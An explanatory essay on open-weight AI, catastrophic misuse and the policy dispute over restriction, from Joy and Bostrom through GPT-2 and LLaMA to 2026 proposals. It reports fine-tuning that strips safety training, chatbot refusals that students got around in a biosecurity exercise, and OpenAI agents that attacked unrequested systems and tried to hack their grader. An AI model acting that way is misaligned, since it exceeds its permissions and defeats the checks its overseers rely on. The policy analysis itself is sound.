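# Catastrophic Misuse and Open AI: The Case for Restriction and Its Critics

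## The argument for restriction and the terms of the dispute

In debates over AI policy, catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The two most discussed cases are biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Some researchers, AI companies and officials argue that advanced AI could enable small groups or individuals to carry out such attacks, and that governments should therefore restrict how companies develop or release the most capable models. Investors, open-source developers and a number of academics disagree. Some think the danger is overstated or badly measured, while others accept the danger but think restriction is a poor response.

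Much of the quarrel concerns models that anyone can download.

### Weights and degrees of access

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over months, on thousands of chips, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organizations helped guide. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

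People often call downloadable models "open source", but "open-weight" is usually more accurate. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and change the model but can't reproduce it. Some developers also attach a license that forbids certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Meta's license prohibited military use of its models, yet they were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

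There are several steps between a secret model and a fully open one. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with examples mostly from 2025.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application or website (Midjourney v7) |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
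| API with fine-tuning | Also give the model further training, on the developer's machines (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it and modify it (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer built it, within the license's limits (BigScience's BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it freely |

The first four rows are closed models and the last three are open-weight ones. The biggest change is between the fourth and fifth rows. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can change its behavior considerably, but the developer still runs the model, sees the requests and can cut the customer off. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

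Developers can release a model to progressively larger groups before publishing it, or keep part of the network on their own servers and publish the rest. Stephen Casper cautioned in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on safeguards research, that such split releases must still be shown to be secure, efficient and competitive. Attackers can also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centers could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

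### What a public release changes

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models to show why releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. A few months later the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a comparable fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

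Releasing a model openly also makes its use hard to monitor. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of misuse and ban accounts, but the developer of an open model doesn't see the requests people run on their own machines. This makes the danger harder to study, because neither side of the dispute can readily observe what people do with open models or how often they do harm.

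Some safeguards are separate programs that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who downloads the model can leave them off. Others come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which fine-tuning can reverse. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the process burdensome, and attempts to do so have had mixed success. Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to have no safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's refusals accidentally when they fine-tune it for an innocent purpose. Users do find prompts that get around the refusals of closed models, but outsiders cannot alter those models in the same way.

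The clearest harm so far falls outside the definition of catastrophic misuse. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is good evidence that people remove safeguards and use the altered models for serious crimes, but it does not show whether anyone could kill thousands of people with a text model.

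The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of central control. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large firm would support. Scientists outside the big companies can study the internals of a near-frontier model, as several groups did with DeepSeek R1, and those who could never pay for training can build on a model someone else trained. Keeping weights private to remove the risks would also remove much of the benefit.

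### The argument in five premises

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner set out the case for restriction as a series of steps to criticize the last one. With the point about open weights added, the case has five premises, each of which has drawn its own objection.

1. AI will give many people abilities that only a few experts now hold. *Objection:* information was never the main obstacle, since building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.
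2. Some of those people want to cause mass harm. *Objection:* very few do, and most attackers prefer simpler means.
3. Defenses will not keep pace. *Objection:* the same models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, provided defenders can get them.
4. Nobody can recall or police weights after their release. *Objection:* true, but what matters is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible.
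5. Restriction would reduce the harm at acceptable cost. *Objection:* equivalent models will spread anyway, and the attempt to stop them would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

The first three premises are about AI in general. They could all be true in a world with no open-weight models, where they would be reasons to worry about closed models with poor safeguards. Only the fourth is specifically about open release, and it meets the least opposition. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies opposing restrictions, grants that released weights are beyond their developer's control. The disagreement is therefore about the other four premises, and a critic needs to defeat only one of them.

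On the first two, official opinion has moved toward concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. But failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than finding one. Özcan and colleagues, who favor caution, acknowledged in 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but said this did not prove safety. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

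The third premise may well be true for one kind of weapon and false for another. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave biology as the case where attackers would have the advantage. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a pandemic-level virus, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American crash program for Covid vaccines showed. In computer security, it is harder to tell whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and software makers can sometimes repair a flaw in days, though owners of old industrial equipment often can't.

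Toner disputes the fifth premise. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Often a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. This matters for terrorism because a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox stays dangerous after better models have overtaken it. To keep such an ability out of circulation indefinitely, a government would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a plot of land came under suspicion. A related argument, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, is that nuclear controls were enormously expensive and still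 only somewhat enforceable, and that they worked as well as they did because bombs depend on a scarce material. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect control over who gets advanced AI to become less feasible as developers multiply, and note that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner would focus on building an "adaptation buffer", the essay's term for the interval between the first appearance of a dangerous ability in a frontier model and its arrival in models that everyone can get. Governments and companies would use that interval for measures such as hardening power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner supports limited delays to lengthen it, and so is closer to some advocates of restriction than it first appears. Both want more time, but they disagree about how much can be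 gained.

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites this estimate in arguing for safer American open models. Such a short lag suggests that withholding one company's weights achieves little unless others do the same. It also leaves a utility or a health ministry only a few months to strengthen its defenses, which normally takes years.

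### Misuse and loss of control

Loss of control is a separate danger, though people on both sides sometimes confuse it with misuse. It means harm from an AI system pursuing ends that its developers and users did not intend, and it requires no malicious person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes the two dangers by imagining a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The country might act on goals of its own, which would be a loss of control. Even if it only followed orders, like a country of mercenaries, there would still be a risk of misuse because a terrorist could hire some of its members.

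A real case of the first kind occurred in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the damage was minimal but feared that a more capable swarm with the same defects could do catastrophic harm.

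Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. Misuse gets worse as dangerous abilities spread to more people. Loss of control can begin inside the company that has the most advanced system, before any release, so limiting downloads does little to prevent it. Toner explicitly leaves loss of control out of the argument for adaptation, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans. Toner also suspects that some advocates of restriction talk about terrorists because AI takeover sounds "wacky", and that they lose credibility by doing so because they seem to be asking for permanent controls when they want a short delay.

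Still, the two dangers overlap in one case. If a developer openly releases the weights of a model that tends to evade oversight, everyone who builds on the model inherits the defect, and the developer cannot fix it for them.

Harm by governments is a third, separate issue. In its statement, Anthropic says its greatest fear is that an authoritarian state might use powerful AI to win lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to that use.

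### Three proposals that go by the name of restriction

One proposal is to slow the development of all frontier models, open and closed, without halting it. Amodei called for this in September 2026, mainly because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because of the OpenAI incident. The plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies and finally to agreements with rival states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Others want to stop frontier development entirely. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues for doing so while leaving open weights alone, because current open models are too weak to start improving themselves. danielms discloses working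 for a company that serves such models, but the position is coherent.

Another proposal is to test models before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The examiner would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane.

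The remaining proposal is to restrict open weights themselves. Versions range from a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models to a tiered scheme by Özcan and colleagues, in which developers would release a model's weights only after credible evidence that they could contain its risks. Anthropic opposes a ban on all open-weight models. It also thinks the ban on business use would not help against terrorism, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

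Testing requirements are hard to separate from limits on openness in practice. Suppose two models have the same dangerous ability, but one is available only through its developer's filters and the other can be downloaded. A realistic test of the downloadable model has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, so it could fail where the first passes, even under a rule that doesn't mention open weights. Supporters would call that an accurate measurement of risk, but a developer of open models may see it as an indirect ban.

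### The parties and their stakes

Most of the companies in the dispute have a financial interest in its outcome. That is a reason to check their claims, but it does not affect whether the five premises are true.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that burdened cheaper downloadable rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that the company was preparing to list its shares while asking to slow a race it was winning. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the June testing proposal was sure to revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei denies that the aim has ever been to protect the company from competition.

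OpenAI also earns most of its money from closed models, but it has published some weights and later signed the July letter. Microsoft organized the letter, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. It rents out the computers on which customers run both open and closed models. Nvidia sells the chips, so it profits when more organizations run their own models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, invests in startups that can build on open weights without paying a frontier company for every request. Meta has used open release to get outsiders to build on its models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting models.

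Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which wins them users abroad. US policymakers worry that open models may spread dangerous abilities, but also that the world may come to build on Chinese technology if American companies withhold theirs.

Academic researchers also have a stake in open weights, since few universities could train a large model themselves. Casper warns about open weights as insistently as anyone, but he also says it is hard to overstate how much good they do by spreading power and making safety research possible.

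## Early arguments about openness and mass harm, 2000–2019

The case for restriction starts from the premise that technology will give many more people destructive abilities. This idea is much older than today's models. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, made it widely known. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had earlier given away a lot of software, so he was not already inclined toward secrecy.

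### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule). Nuclear bombs required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programs. Joy expected the newer technologies to require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication increased the danger, because an engineered organism can multiply after its release, while a bomb explodes only once. He recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague, and he considered it lucky that the serial bomber Theodore Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

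Joy considered building defenses against each technology but rejected the idea because he thought the defenses would come too late and might be as dangerous as the threat. He saw "relinquishment" as the only alternative, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. In his account, the United States saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. People who want to keep model weights private argue in much the same way that models take great effort to train but are easy to copy.

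The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. Joy did see that enforcement would be difficult. Companies, not military laboratories, were developing the new technologies, so inspectors would have to intrude on trade secrets and private life on a scale nobody had tried. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Some of Joy's forecasts also failed. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", tiny machines able to build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one.

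### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later generalized this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, not careful policy.

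Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed it. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. After a few cities were destroyed, states might have confiscated glass and batteries, executed people who hid them and paid informers to watch their neighbors. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the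 pessimistic one, societies break apart and fight until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that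 it is false.

A weapon could threaten civilization even if it were harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If each team could make only one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But civilization would probably fall within a few years if a team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, because only one team would have to succeed.

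Bostrom considers four remedies. The first is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, but governments and scientists could slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Like Toner's adaptation buffer, this would buy time. The second is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilization could take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would be enough and half would not.

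The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would also be necessary, because one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

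Bostrom grants that a system able to stop any forbidden act would be just as useful to a tyrant. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress everyone else, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe strengthens the objection. It includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future as well as extinction, so a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would surely qualify.

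Bostrom's main answer is that a government might build a surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off, because the system would take years to build and a new danger might give only days or hours of warning. He admits that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely. The choice then depends on how probable a black ball is and how probable a lasting tyranny is, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. Bostrom declines to say which matters more. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

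The objection shows that the world's possible vulnerability is not enough to make total surveillance the safer choice, though it does not refute the hypothesis itself. It has much less force against narrower measures. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Closed AI models work similarly, since users can request outputs but can't obtain the model itself.

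### What wider access does to the number of attacks

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. A simple calculation shows why such a small share could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year one in every million people capable of a mass attack attempts one. Then:

expected attempts per year = number of capable people × 1/1,000,000

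If 1,000 people are capable, the expected number of attempts is 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If 1,000,000 people are capable, it is one a year. The number rises because more people could act on the wish to do harm, even though nobody has become more malicious.

The thousandfold increase depends on several assumptions, and relaxing any of them changes it a great deal. The figures below are also invented.

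| What is assumed | Yearly figure, 1,000 people | Yearly figure, 1,000,000 people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, if everyone is equally likely to try | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| Attempts, if newcomers are 100 times less likely to try than the original 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 times |
| Successes, if half the original group's attempts work but only 1 in 1,000 of the newcomers' | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 3 times |
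| Successes, if every attempt would work but new defenses stop 99 percent | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 times |

The first row treats skill and intent as independent, but they may be related. Someone who has spent ten years becoming a virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong, so experts could be less dangerous than newcomers who gain the same ability. People who already want to attack would also seek out a tool that makes it possible. If newcomers were ten times as likely to try as the original group, there would be about ten attempts a year instead of one. One attempt may also make others more likely, since Bostrom expects that a spectacular attack would give other people the idea.

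The third row accounts for tacit knowledge. If AI supplies the instructions but not the practical skill, most newcomers fail and the increase is threefold instead of a thousandfold. Even that may be serious, because if an attack would kill a million people, a threefold increase raises the average yearly toll from 500 to 1,500 deaths. The fourth row drops the assumption that defenses stay the same, and it shows why much of the later argument is about whether the technology that helps attackers also helps defenders.

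### OpenAI's promise and the first objections

When OpenAI began in December 2015, its founding statement described it as a nonprofit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence with the ending "as is possible safely", a condition missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

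The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs working together would contain the occasional bad actor. Musk said the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. They were relying on the fourth row of the calculation above, since if a million people gain an ability, nearly all of them are potential defenders. This works only if defenders can use AI to stop an attack that someone else has started with it, and a large majority of decent people offers little protection against a new virus until someone has a vaccine.

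*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, opened with a parable. Some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, and they mail the plans to every household. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb blows up half the planet, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

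Despite the parable, Alexander was mainly worried about loss of control. If Dr. Evil got a usable superintelligence, he wrote, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that someone could control one at all. His villain was "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't want to hurt anyone but skips the safety tests to finish first. Open publication would have given Dr. Amoral the careful researchers' work. The argument assumed that progress would be sudden and control difficult, and Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He thought Dr. Evil would be a real problem only if AI could quickly become stronger than the US military while still obeying its owner. Alexander wrote about open AI again in 2026, when downloadable models were far more capable.

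The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that people should know how AI works and what its owners use it for. He hoped to turn public opinion against large secret projects. Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), reported disagreement within the AI safety community and said many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating so much power in a few hands.

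OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, accepted a good part of Alexander's case. In a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quoted, Sutskever wrote that if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He said it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as the technology got closer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He still thought sharing was the right strategy for the moment because it helped with recruitment.

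Bostrom examined this kind of plan in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In the near term, he thought, almost any increase in openness was probably good, since more people could use existing techniques at little extra cost. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together, differing mainly in data and computing power. If the leading team then needs six months to make its system safe, it cannot pause that long without being overtaken by a less careful team.

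Bostrom also had an answer to Musk. He saw an advantage in openness, which would make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. But if attack took fewer resources than defense in some field, such as biotechnology, all the groups capable of attacking would be less likely to refrain as their number grew. A laboratory could try to gain the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and closing later, but Bostrom pointed out that a promise to share AI's benefits is not credible if the laboratory can withdraw it when the benefits become large.

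These early arguments were about publishing ideas and code. Bostrom's list of things a developer might open includes source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but doesn't list trained weights separately. In 2016, someone using a published algorithm still had a great deal of work to do, much more than someone using published weights.

### When publication helps defenders

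*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, early 2020) addresses the general question of when publishing dangerous knowledge makes people safer. It responds to AI researchers who had borrowed their rules for publication from computer security, where specialists usually publish the software flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to repair them. The paper defines the offense-defense balance of a piece of knowledge as how much it helps attackers compared with how much it helps defenders.

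Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps most those who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who cannot afford the training. The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders also depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will look for one, and what it costs to deploy it everywhere it is needed.

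Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Other fields look different:

- **Locks.** In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.
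- **Biology.** Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of trying. For viruses like that, knowing how to make one does little to help anyone stop it.
- **Nuclear weapons.** A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the weaknesses exploited by AI that imitates people are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they can't be fixed by sending out an update. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI research. They did not measure how large the fraction was, and they left out benefits other than security, which might still justify publishing.

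Their framework does not support a single rule for AI, since the same model may both find software flaws and help design viruses.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a popular defense of publication, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They wanted researchers to ask instead what they would like the whole field to decide. This conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which counts only the risk that one release adds. Marginal risk seems the right test for a single company whose rivals will publish regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for a government that can bind all the companies under its authority, though it is less useful when the rivals are abroad.

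### GPT-2's staged release

A dispute over openness began on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper but withheld the full weights, the training code and the data. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped found Anthropic.

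OpenAI was concerned about misleading news stories, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. It did not mention weapons, and none of these harms would meet the definition of catastrophic misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would only limit who had it at first and give people time to discuss what to do. The company said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision.

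Many academics thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative response from language researchers, some of whom said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers had to get used to considering misuse before they released anything.

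OpenAI then published progressively larger versions of the model. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8 percent of the full size and the second, released in May, was about a quarter. Synced (2019) reported that a version about half the full size followed in August and the complete model on November 5. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* that the intervals gave researchers time to analyze risks and benefits before the next release.

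By August OpenAI had results from researchers at Cornell, who found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the samples because the test imitated a propaganda operation. Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. A practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, but the available ones reached only the low to mid 90s, and fine-tuning the model made its text harder to catch. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

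OpenAI's effort to limit access to GPT-2 was not working very well. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their version to show that a malicious person could easily reproduce it too. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team also held back its largest version for some months.

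When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no one doing so. It added that it could not know about every threat.

Opponents of restriction came to treat GPT-2 as the standard example of a false alarm, because OpenAI had called the model too risky to publish, students had copied it within months, and nothing terrible had followed. Advocates of restriction learned to test a model before release and widen access gradually. The evidence does not fully support either lesson. The full model was unavailable for most of the period in which OpenAI looked for misuse, and nobody could observe what people did in private with the smaller versions. There is also no sign that the nine-month delay prevented a particular harm, since reliable detectors still did not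 exist when it ended. Most importantly, GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, so its release provided little evidence about the danger from a model that understands virology.

OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had foreseen. It offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through a programming interface, and did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

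## Leaked weights, biology tests and the first proposals for limits, 2023

At the start of 2023 the strongest language models were mostly closed. In February Meta released LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion weights in its largest version, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, as Computing (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

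### From LLaMA to Llama 2

A Stanford group soon showed how cheaply outsiders could adapt Meta's model. It fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, an early case of distillation, and got a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) cite this in *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of how quickly AI abilities spread, though they note that such imitations seem to fall short of the original. The Stanford group took its model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

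In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, senators from opposite parties who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand an explanation. They said the company appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As evidence, they wrote that LLaMA would produce a note in which the writer poses as somebody's son and asks for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT would refuse. The actual misuse they cited was minor. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators expected spam, fraud and malware, and did not mention biological weapons. They also granted that open models let more people look for flaws and help keep a few corporations from dominating the field.

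In July, Meta went on to publish the weights of Llama 2, including versions it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that someone posted an "uncensored" version of the smallest model, without these refusals, two days later. An altered version of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, cost about $200 to make, while renting the computers to train the original would have cost $3 million to $6 million. Two other groups also reported that the largest model's safety training was easy to undo.

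Nobody on either side seriously disputes this result, and Casper and colleagues were still reporting much the same of open-weight models in 2026. It shows that an altered model will answer a question about viruses, for example, but the answer may still be useless. In 2023 the published experiments on whether models could give useful answers were two small studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

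### Two studies at MIT

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a classroom exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to learn from chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. They could use GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and some open models.

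Between them, the groups got chatbots to name four viruses that experts regard as pandemic threats. The chatbots also outlined how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed to published protocols, and suggested that a person without the skills could hire someone who had them. Two groups had to work around occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

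An hour-long classroom exercise is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, and their own analysis was more reassuring. They judged that smallpox would certainly spread but was out of reach for non-scientists. They thought the other three viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic because people already had some immunity or the virus spread poorly. The chatbots had also missed one of the obstacles to making smallpox.

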